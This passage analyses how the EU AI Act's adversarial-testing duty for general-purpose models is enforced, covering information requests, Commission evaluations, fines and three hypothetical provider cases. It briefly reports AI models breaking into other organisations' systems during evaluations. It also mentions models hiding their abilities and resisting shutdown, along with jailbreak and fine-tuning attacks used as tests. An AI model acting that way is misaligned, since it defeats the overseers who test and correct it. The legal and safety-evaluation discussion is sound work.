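Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). Annex XI requires only descriptions and results, but the Commission could use its power to request additional information to get the prompts that adversarial testers tried and the model's answers, if it needs them to judge the testing.

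Before requesting information from a provider, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline.

The AI Act's provisions on models don't include a power to search offices. The Omnibus gave the AI Office such a power for certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They might inspect a company because of its chatbot and find a damaging test report on the underlying model. Information from such an inspection may be used only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole Act, so the Commission could probably use the report in a case under Article 55.

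### The regulator as an outside tester

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* lists two permitted purposes. The first is to assess compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, such an alert should have the support of at least a simple majority.

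The Commission, or experts it appoints, could evaluate a model by testing it adversarially. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure. Testers may also get every level of access that the provider's employees have, and may be allowed to change the system's state while they interact with the model. They could, for example, run a fine-tuning attack or insert an email about a shutdown halfway through a simulated task. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

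The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Without logs, the provider will find it harder to check the Commission's results, and it gets access to the case file only after the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings that may lead to a fine.

These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had called for significant improvements to the draft.

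The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, choose them from the scientific panel or hire them under the EU's procurement rules. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. If a biologist was contracted to test one company's model in January, the Commission must consider that contract in September even if it wants her to test a competitor's model. The contract doesn't automatically exclude her. Automatic exclusion would rule out many people with the right experience, because they gained it by working for developers.

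Even a successful attack by the Commission's testers wouldn't prove a breach of Article 55(1)(a). Suppose they find a universal jailbreak in 20 minutes. The provider may have tested carefully and missed it, or found it and judged the risk acceptable. The evidence of a breach would be much stronger if researchers had published the same attack a year earlier and the provider's records showed that nobody had tried it. A provider that never tested its model is in breach even if the Commission's testers attack it for a month without success.

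### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

The provision in Article 93 on measures to comply with the Act covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the adversarial testing duty. Read literally, it lets the Commission tell a company to complete its technical documentation but not to carry out adversarial testing. This looks like a numbering mistake, since Article 54 concerns the representatives of foreign providers. A recital in the Omnibus contains a similar mistake, citing Article 54(2) where it evidently means Article 55(2). Until the text is corrected, the Commission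 can still accept a binding commitment to test or threaten a fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), an article by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. The Commission can impose a fine only if the infringement was intentional or negligent, and the amount depends on the infringement's nature, gravity and duration. According to Mondaq, the same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation.

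Article 101 requires the Commission to give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to respond and limits the response to 50 pages. Annexes that serve purely as evidence don't count towards the limit, so a provider can attach its test transcripts. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it.

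For a continuing infringement, the Commission has five years from the day the infringement ends to impose a fine. If a company releases a model in 2026 without adversarial testing and the infringement continues until it withdraws the model in 2029, the deadline is in 2034. Each step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. A company could challenge this in court because Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a temporary ban seems to be neither. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only specifies when it may do so.

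The Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk systems but left Articles 55, 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged, so providers of general-purpose models get no extra time.

### The first requests for information

The Commission added staff to prepare for enforcement. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission had set up a team of 38. This team may be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

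By then OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. An official quoted in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". It did so within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

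Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed this first use of the new powers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates it to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he may have seen the letters.

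The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include adversarial testing. The Commission can more easily enforce external evaluation against signatories, which have promised to use outside evaluators, than against companies bound only by the Act.

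The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply is optional. For AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But according to Mondaq, requests to model providers are legally binding, and providers can be fined for ignoring them.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the incidents happened during internal tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release. This objection is weaker for models already on the market, such as Claude Opus 4.7.

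In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq attributes that figure to a separate set of requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more plausible, since few companies have models with systemic risk. Arab 48 also noted that a request for information doesn't establish a breach.

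The AI Office has other sources of information. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a channel for firms that build on others' models, and a whistleblower tool, which an engineer could use to report that her employer had skipped its tests. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### A provider that runs only fixed benchmarks

Courts haven't yet decided how much testing is enough, but three invented cases can illustrate the arguments. In each, a company released a model with systemic risk in September 2026. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concerns risk management within a company, illustrates how to interpret the Code. It considers the Code's wording, context and purpose, as well as proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

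Suppose a company runs 12 benchmarks with 30,000 questions on biology, hacking and other dangerous subjects, but never tries to defeat a safeguard or catch the model hiding its abilities. Under the Act alone, the case for a breach is strong, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing.

The company's best defence would be that one of the benchmarks consists of 2,000 known jailbreaks. That would make the benchmark adversarial, at least in a modest sense, and the dispute would then be about its quality. The Commission would ask how old the prompts were and whether the company had trained the model to refuse them. Without such a benchmark, the company could argue only that questions about dangerous subjects are adversarial in themselves, and that reading conflicts with *effet utile*.

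A company that has signed the Code fails to follow it if it tests its model only with fixed benchmark questions, whatever the model can do. Measure 3.2 gives benchmarks as an example of an evaluation method, but it also requires open-ended testing, which fixed questions can't provide. The company can argue that low scores show its model is too weak to need much safeguard testing, but a low score is poor evidence of weakness if nobody tried to bring out the model's full abilities.

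### A provider that runs only internal jailbreak tests

Another company has 15 employees attack its finished model for six weeks. They find 40 jailbreaks. The company documents all of them and fixes 37. It does no other evaluation.

This case is the most evenly balanced under the Act alone. The company did what Annex XI gives as an example of adversarial testing, and Recital 114 allows internal testers. The Commission's best argument is that adversarial testing is only part of a model evaluation. The company knows how to get past its safeguards, but it may not know how much harm would follow. For example, a jailbroken model might produce a recipe for a nerve agent that looks convincing but would not work.

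The company could reply that chemists had checked the answers, so the jailbreaks also revealed what the model could do. That would be a good defence on chemical weapons but a poor one on loss of control, because persuading a model to break a rule doesn't show whether it would resist a shutdown on its own. The Commission would probably succeed if the company had no other evidence about loss of control. Proportionality would still favour a much smaller fine than for a company that had done nothing.

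The Code makes the company's position worse because it requires outside evaluators and serious elicitation, normally with access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The company could avoid using outside evaluators by showing that its model was similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, but that comparison needs benchmark scores, which the company doesn't have. It could also avoid using them by showing that it had searched properly and found none, but that wouldn't excuse the lack of capability tests.

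### A provider that tests well but keeps no usable record

A third company spends €4 million on testing. Its staff and two independent firms test a helpful-only version of its model, attack the safeguards and try to remove them by fine-tuning. But they discuss their findings in a chat program that deletes messages after 30 days. The only record left is a set of 12 slides with the conclusion that the model "performed well".

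The Act requires the company to document its adversarial testing, so the Commission has a straightforward case. The company can argue that the Act prescribes no format and that slides are documents. If the outside firms kept their transcripts, the company can also argue that a proper record existed all along, though not in its own files. That would be a reasonable defence for the outside tests, but it wouldn't cover the tests run by the company's own staff, and nobody could work out from the slides which attacks the staff tried.

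If a company tested well but kept poor records, its fine should be lower, because poor record-keeping is less serious than a failure to test. But the company will have difficulty proving that the tests were good, since invoices can show that it paid for them but not what the testers found.

A signatory that no longer had the messages from its evaluations would face a problem sooner, because it owes the AI Office a Model Report around the time of release, with results and random samples from each relevant evaluation. It couldn't produce those samples without the messages, even though Measure 10.1 asks for descriptions rather than raw logs and lets it compile some information on request.

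If the Commission requested the company's file and staff presented an account written from memory as the original record, the answer would be misleading, and the company could also be fined for that. If the company admitted that the records were gone, the Commission could treat the information as insufficient and conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. That evaluation would show how the model behaves now, but not what the testers found before its release.
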